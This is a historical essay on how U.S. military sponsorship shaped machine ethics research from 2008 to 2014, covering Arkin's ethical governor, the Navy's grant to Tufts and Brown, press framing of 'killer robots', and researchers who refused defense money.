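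However, Singer's point is about the sponsor's purpose, and a researcher can pursue his own question even if the sponsor has another use in mind for the work. The baseball researcher may have been wrong about why the Navy paid him and still have been studying exactly what he wanted. Forman would have answered that the physicists also felt they were studying what they wanted.

### What researchers said about their sponsors

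Arkin said he was happy to take military money as long as nobody restricted what he could publish. He kept his work unclassified so that he could discuss it with anyone in the world. This condition is sensible, but it only protects researchers' freedom to report their findings. The sponsor still decides which projects to pay for, and so can influence which questions researchers study.

Arkin had thought about refusing military money, as Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, did after the Second World War. Wiener also condemned colleagues who took it. Arkin admired him but told Ubois that Wiener had been "run over by the juggernaut of the industrial defense complex". Arkin had also heard that "cybernetics" became an unacceptable word in grant proposals for years afterwards. If that is true, sponsors clearly shaped the field's vocabulary, though Arkin offered it only as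 his understanding. He concluded that a critic does more good from inside, where they can help steer the work.

Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist and a Quaker, has refused military funding throughout his career. He told Trinity News that military agencies do fund "virtuous research", but that taking even harmless money would blur the message he wanted to send. He called his refusal "a testimony". His objection does not depend on whether military money changes the questions researchers ask.

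Illah Nourbakhsh is another exception. According to Connecticut Public, few academic roboticists in the United States had avoided military money. With so few, it is hard to tell what roboticists would have studied without the Defense Department. The Andersons are a useful comparison partly because they came from outside robotics.

The Andersons also adapted, in a way, by keeping to small practical problems, though in response to sceptical colleagues rather than the military. Until a few years ago they held that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, because people disagree too much about such decisions. Anyone with that view would have been unlikely to apply for Arkin's grant, so at least some of the difference between the Hartford and Georgia Tech projects existed before either agency funded them.

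### Questions that nobody paid for

None of the main American awards up to 2014 paid for a study whose central question was whether anyone should build armed robots. Defense-funded researchers raised that question only while pursuing others. Lin and colleagues asked whether just-war theory and the laws of war allow autonomous fighting robots "in the first place", but they had already said they did not intend to delay the research.

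The Army's survey asked people directly whether a robot may take human life, and most respondents said no. But Arkin said the results were meant to help the military "judiciously determine" the "most effective and appropriate usage" of such weapons, which treated the majority's opposition as information about where and how to use them.

Arkin's reliance on law had a similar effect. His governor was a cautious way to design a weapon, but the laws of war are written on the assumption that wars will happen, and they regulate how people kill in them. A designer who starts from these laws can identify many cases in which a robot must hold its fire without ever asking whether it should be armed.

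Arkin justified this by saying that the technology was coming "with or without my participation". Bello, who was not writing only about weapons, made the same argument from the sponsor's side. He wrote that researchers must "move past discussions" of whether to build machines that can handle moral situations, since people were already building them, and should discuss how to build them with the least harm. People who think a technology is inevitable will study how to make it safer, while those who think it can be stopped will campaign against it, so an agency that wants research proposals will hear mainly from the first group. Arkin told Ubois that he was not averse to a ban on autonomous weapons, but he did not expect one soon and did not want to wait.

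Military sponsorship probably explains part of this gap, but the civilian awards have the same gap. The National Science Foundation published the Andersons' hope that an ethical dimension would make autonomous machines "more socially acceptable", and the 2011 abstract, also on Grantome, contains a similar promise. Lin and colleagues hoped to head off a public backlash. Each team assumed that the machines would come and that people ought to be able to accept them. Few people who doubt that anyone should build ethical machines choose to work on machine ethics, since building them is the field's purpose.

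Critics such as Sparrow and Asaro did raise questions about armed robots, and the Navy's study drew on both. But American agencies had no program for people who wanted to set limits on robotics rather than build robots. Arkin remarked on this in the 2008 interview. The European Commission had paid for a roadmap on the ethics of robotics, and the South Korean government was paying for a charter based on it, but he knew of nothing like that in the United States, "and no funding to support that".

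## How did defense money affect the field's public image?

Between 2008 and 2014, defense money made machine ethics look to many readers like a plan to build killer robots. Reporters described Arkin's Army project that way, which fit the project's subject, but many also described the Navy's 2014 grant that way, although it mostly funded work on rescue, medicine and everyday morality. Critics also made the more serious charge that research on ethical robots would make armed robots respectable.

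### The civilian robot

The Andersons did most of the work of telling the public about their robot. Their 2010 article in Scientific American briefly mentioned the "classic nightmare scenario" of machines that turn on people, then described a scene in an assisted-living home where two residents want the television remote. The robot gives it to the woman who wants to watch *The Price Is Right* and explains that the other resident got to watch a favorite show the day before. UConn Today described the Andersons' real robot as "toddler-sized" and reported that the couple wanted above all to refute the science-fiction image of robots that harm people.

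They had a practical reason to care about that image. They warned that the public might reject autonomous robots altogether if people suspected that intelligent robots could behave unethically. The article's timeline of machine ethics starts with a humanoid robot by Leonardo da Vinci and ends with their own robot. It includes the first person killed by a robot, in a factory accident in 1979, but not Arkin's ethical governor, which was only a year old. The article does not mention that the Army had paid for any machine ethics work.

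### Robot soldiers

Arkin's design report reached the trade press in early 2008. GCN's *The ethics of robot warriors* asked how to program ethics into robots that "wipe out enemy combatants, terrorists and other threats to our freedom". The rest of the article soberly explained that Arkin's method starts with every lethal response a robot could make and applies constraints from the laws of war, and it called the approach much simplified.

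Newspapers associated the research with killer robots. In December 2008 the Daily Telegraph's Tim Shipman reported that the Army and Navy had hired experts to prevent "an amoral Terminator-style killing machine". The scientist in his headline, *Pentagon hires British scientist to help build robot soldiers* (2008), was Colin Allen, a philosopher of science and mind who had just published *Moral Machines* with Wendell Wallach. Allen was a consultant on the California Polytechnic study, which produced a report but did not build robots. He tried to widen the subject by mentioning computers that approve credit cards or help hospitals decide which patients to resuscitate, but those examples appeared well below the robot soldiers. On the same day, Oneindia's *Pentagon aims to build 'ethical' robot soldiers that won't commit war crimes* (2008) repeated the story for Indian readers, with the Terminator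 near the top.

Shipman also reported that by 2010 the United States would have invested $4 billion in autonomous systems "on the basis that" they would not feel fear or a desire for vengeance. That sum is more than 13,000 times Arkin's $300,000 grant. The newspaper had credited the Pentagon with a moral motive that it had not claimed, and Arkin was still complaining six years later that this reasoning was his, not the military's.

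The New York Times Magazine included Arkin's "guilty robots" in its 2009 issue on the year's best ideas. According to *“Guilty Robots” in NYT Magazine Ideas 2009 Issue* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, the magazine's writer, Dara Kerr, asked readers to imagine robots that follow Kant's categorical imperative and act from a sense of moral duty. But Arkin's governor only checks proposed attacks against a list of rules.

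### May 2014

The universities announced the naval grant on 9 May 2014 under the title *Teaching robots right from wrong* (2014) and described a project that could lead to robots "capable of making moral decisions". In Brown University's version (2014), Malle argued that once robots deal with people and make more decisions, "keeping robots amoral would simply be unethical". The tone was similar to the University of Connecticut's story about the Andersons.

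The tone changed when reporters outside the universities wrote about the research. *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, in the Christian magazine WORLD, has almost the same title as the universities' article, with "U.S. military" added. The magazine correctly reported that the research would focus on non-combat work such as firefighting and search and rescue, then devoted the second half of the article to Arkin and armed robots.

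Tucker's Defense One article, which many others relied on, had the headline "Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals". The Navy was actually paying universities for basic research. Tucker illustrated the growth of autonomy with two experimental warplanes, the Taranis and the X-47B, neither of them part of the project. He also asked three outsiders what they thought of the grant:

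- Steven Omohundro, an artificial intelligence researcher, welcomed it. He said the military was quickly creating systems that would have to make moral decisions, and that people's lives and property depended on those decisions.
- Wallach was also in favor. He said a robot might choose better than a person because it could consider more courses of action, but he called the problem "significantly difficult" and wasn't sure it had an answer.
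- Noel Sharkey did not expect the project to produce a moral robot, because a robot with rules of ethics "won't really care". He thought that scheduling help for wounded soldiers was a good example of what such a system could do. It would be "deeply troubling", he said, if the military extended the system to weapons that decide whom to kill.

Sharkey was therefore objecting to a possible later use, not to the rescue work. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Killer Robots Learn to Follow the Rules of War?* soon dropped that distinction, repeating his line about robots that don't care but leaving out his approval of the medical example. The article predicted that robots would stay in non-combat roles for the foreseeable future, but it ran under a photograph of an armed robot from the company iRobot.

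Other outlets went further. International Business Times reported that the money would go toward a robot "with a consciousness, quite like humans", though the Navy had not asked for one. TheBlaze (2014) described the goal as a "preprogrammed moral code", though the team was trying to get beyond fixed rules. Reason's *The Problem of Military Robot Ethics* moved within a few sentences from moral robots to "Killer robots! Coming soon to a government near you." In *US Navy wants smart robots with morals, ethics*, Payne (2014) reposted a summary from the technology site Slashdot that mentioned SkyNet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films, in the same sentence as the Navy's plans for rescue and medicine.

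The coverage of the Tufts project is the best evidence that the sponsor affected the field's image. Arkin's project was about killing, so reporters would have written about killer robots whoever had paid for it. The Tufts project was mostly about other things, and the clearest reason to mention killer robots was that the Navy was paying for it.

The timing also mattered. The announcement came a few days before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons, and Tucker began his article with that meeting. The headlines might have been milder if the Navy had announced the grant in a quieter month. The comparison with the Andersons is also unequal, because they wrote one of the two accounts of their robot and Susan Anderson's university published the other. Even the Andersons had to start with the nightmare scenario, so a civilian sponsor did not free the field from its association with science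 fiction.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

The phrase "killer robots" appeared in academic work as well as in headlines. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) is a philosophy paper on who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity. It presents the Army's plan for a "robot army" by 2012 as the latest example of military interest in such weapons.

In 2009 Sparrow, Sharkey, Peter Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who wanted international limits on armed robots. Three of the four had contributed to a Navy-funded study at California Polytechnic the year before, Asaro as a consultant and the other two in discussions. So the researchers and their critics came from the same small circle, and the Navy had paid for some of their early discussions.

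The dispute then moved into politics in April 2013, when a coalition that included Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which demanded a ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. That month Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, reported that states would probably want to use such weapons for targeted killing. He called for a moratorium on their development. Defense Department policy did not reassure critics such as Heather Roff, a scholar at the University of Denver, who called it "disconcerting" that the department could change its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons without asking Congress.

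Supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons met in Geneva in May 2014. According to Smithsonian magazine, Human Rights Watch and officials from Pakistan, Egypt, Cuba and the Vatican wanted an outright ban, while most countries, especially those with the most advanced robots, did not. Sharkey and Arkin debated whether engineers could build morality into the weapons. Arkin opposed a ban but was open to a moratorium until researchers found out whether robots could follow the laws of war.

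The meeting made Arkin the best-known public representative of machine ethics in the debate, and he was defending research on armed robots. That probably did more to connect the field with weapons than the size of any grant did. Newspaper readers who had heard of only one person trying to make robots ethical had most likely heard of Arkin, who disagreed with the Vatican about killing by robots.

### Does the research make armed robots respectable?

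The harshest version of the charge is in Truthout's *The Three Laws of Pentagon Robotics*, an opinion article that accuses philosophy professors of applying "a varnish of 'morality'" to machines for murder. The article wrongly assumes that the robots would obey every order. Arkin's design allowed a robot to refuse, and the Tufts team had robots that did. The charge does not depend on that mistake, though, because a weapon that sometimes refuses an order is easier to defend in public than one that never does. The more the research succeeds, the more it helps make armed robots look moral.

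People inside the field took the charge seriously. The Moral Machines (2012) blog, reporting on a column by Allen in The New York Times, raised the question of whether talk of artificial moral agents might lower the barriers to war. Arkin's list of objections in *Ethical Robots in Warfare* included the danger that the military would co-opt ethics research to justify "other political agendas", but he did not answer it separately, for lack of space. Tucker suggested that the Navy could benefit because proof that robots can do even limited "moral math" might calm public anger about armed drones.

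In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) discussed the suspicion that the Army and Navy were looking for "cover" for more impersonal ways of killing. He thought this underestimated military officers, many of whom "have deep moral concerns about modern warfare". He is probably right about many officers, but research can provide cover even if the people who commissioned it were sincere, because someone else can quote it later for another purpose.

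Arkin's main reply is that lethal autonomous weapons are inevitable, as he told scientists at the Army Research Laboratory in September 2014. McNally (2014) reports in *Seeking the ethical robot* that he pointed to cruise missiles, Patriot missiles, the Navy's Aegis cruisers and, by some definitions, land mines. The Defense Department's recent budget requests for autonomous systems suggest that he was right. But the example of land mines also supports the other side. Most countries agreed to give up antipersonnel mines in a 1997 treaty, although the United States never joined and several countries that border Russia have since left. The treaty did not eliminate the mines, but for many years it made them rarer and more shameful to use, and the campaigners wanted the same for killer robots.

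The reply also leaves part of the charge unanswered. If the weapons are certain to come, it makes sense to work on making them less terrible, but an expert who predicts this may discourage people from trying to stop them.

A better reply is that restraint in robots can save civilians. If Arkin is right about that, ethical robots would deserve some respect, and the charge that the research is varnish would fail. But civilians benefit only after someone builds a robot that can recognize them and an army installs the restraints, while an official can cite the research to make military robots look respectable as soon as it appears.

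Sharkey also told Scientific American that he had doubts about the first condition. TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* reported his estimate that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away. It also reported his complaint that the American military's discussions of robot ethics relied on a view of artificial intelligence "based on science fiction". Recognition software has since improved much faster than most people expected, so his estimate may prove far too long. His complaint was fair at the time, though, because an official who thinks the problem is nearly solved will trust the robot too quickly.

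In a 2013 lecture that WORLD quoted, Arkin described his safeguard as "if you don't know what something is, you don't shoot". The rule is good for a robot that detects its own uncertainty, but it does not help if the robot is confident and wrong, for example if it has learned to recognize rifles and mistakes a farmer's long tool for one.

The second condition also remains unmet. As far as the public record shows, the Army has not adopted the governor, so it has probably not saved anyone yet. However, there is little sign that the military has used the research as cover. The Army's technology magazine published McNally's article about Arkin's talk, and a National Defense University article cited Arkin's book, but nobody has shown that either one helped to get a weapon approved. Arkin also said in the Army's magazine that "we should not create robot armies even if it were possible", because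 people need to be present in war to understand how horrible it is. An army that wanted the research only as cover would be unlikely to publish that statement.

The Navy's defenders could reply that most uses are not lethal. This is true of the Tufts project, judging by its published papers, and critics who treated the whole grant as weapons research were unfair to the project. It is not true of Arkin's governor, whose only purpose is to control a weapon. Nonlethal work could also have lethal uses later, because software that decides when a care robot may break a rule could do the same for an armed robot.

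### Researchers who refuse the money

Some roboticists avoid the problem by refusing all defense money. Benjamin Kuipers's "testimony" was to turn it down even for harmless projects. He made that decision after finishing his doctorate in the late 1970s, when the only funding on offer was for smart cruise missiles, according to Trinity News.

Arkin answered researchers like Kuipers by arguing that refusing defense money does not stop them from contributing to military systems. If robotics research is significant and openly published, he wrote, "it will be put to use in military systems by someone, somewhere, someday". He thought the only real alternative was to give up robotics research completely, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed.

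Joanna Bryson, an artificial intelligence researcher, came to a similar view after years of avoiding military work. In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) wrote that the Air Force's research office invited her to study cultural variation in 2008. The Air Force proposal was based on her own research on the evolution of language. She accepted partly because American planners had made deadly mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq by misunderstanding how people there would behave. When an acquaintance asked how she could do work that might affect where a bomb falls, Bryson answered that she published her software openly, so anyone could already use it. The acquaintance replied angrily that she, too, studied the evolution of language, and did so because it "can't be used for anything good or bad".

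The story is a good answer to people who think basic research is harmless, but a weaker one to Kuipers, who never claimed that his work had no military uses. He wanted other people to see him refuse military funding, and they can see that whatever happens to his published results. The drawback is that he treats a study that might prevent killing the same way as a missile. A refusal that allowed exceptions would be fairer to individual projects but harder for outsiders to notice.

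Bryson had taken a job in England largely because she was unwilling to seek money for battlefield robotics, which she recalled as the only kind of systems AI that the United States was funding in the early 2000s. Her claim about funding is probably too strong, but if even a few people with her doubts left the country or the subject, American robotics would have seemed more comfortable with military money than its researchers originally were.

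Most people seem to judge military funding case by case. In Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, a self-described "peacenik" admitted to a paid job offering the government ideas about terrorism. The writer had reasoned that it could do no harm as long as the ideas didn't violate any principles, and called this a rationalization. Many researchers could be rationalizing in the same way, since it is easy to find a reason why one's own project is harmless.

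### Did the association last?

A full answer would require counts of press coverage over many years or repeated surveys of the field, but one group's record offers a partial answer. Patrick Lin's group at California Polytechnic, which wrote the Navy's 2008 report, keeps a list of its projects, articles and press appearances. All three articles that the group contributed between 2009 and 2011 concern military subjects. Of the ten from 2013 and 2014, seven concern cars. The list also includes 15 different news items about sex robots from a single day in July 2017. The group's later research grants came from the National Science Foundation, for studies of predictive policing and robot cooks.

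The group kept working on military subjects. Its members took part in United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons in 2015, and Lin joined a task force on artificial intelligence and national security in 2020. One of its July 2014 articles was titled "What Google Cars Can Learn From Killer Robots", so for a while the military case served as a model for the civilian one. By the late 2010s, though, reporters who called the group were much more likely to ask about car crashes than missiles. One group's own list is not enough evidence of what happened to the whole field, and the change may have come more from the arrival of driverless cars than from any change in sponsors.

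Worries about sponsors also came to include technology companies. Wallach, who had welcomed the Navy's grant in 2014, opened *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex* (2022) with the 1969 student strike at Harvard over the university's part in the Vietnam War. Wallach's main concern in the commentary was that technology companies' money was helping to tie universities to the military and silence dissenters.

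The largest gap in the evidence is public opinion. In their paper on whether machines may take lives to save lives, Malle and Scheutz noted that "killer robots" had been in the news for quite some time but that few researchers had asked ordinary people when a robot may use lethal force. They put a new version of their mine dilemma to 199 people. Thirty-six percent thought it wrong to sacrifice the one miner, and 16 percent thought it wrong not to, with no difference between the robot and the man. The respondents did not seem to judge the robot more harshly for being a robot, but the dilemma was set in a mine rather than on a battlefield, and it did not address who had paid for the robot.

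Arkin's 2007 survey included questions about war but left out the sponsor. To find out whether defense money damaged public trust in machine ethics, researchers could give two groups the same description of a rescue robot, tell one group that the Navy paid for the robot and the other that the National Science Foundation did, and compare their answers.
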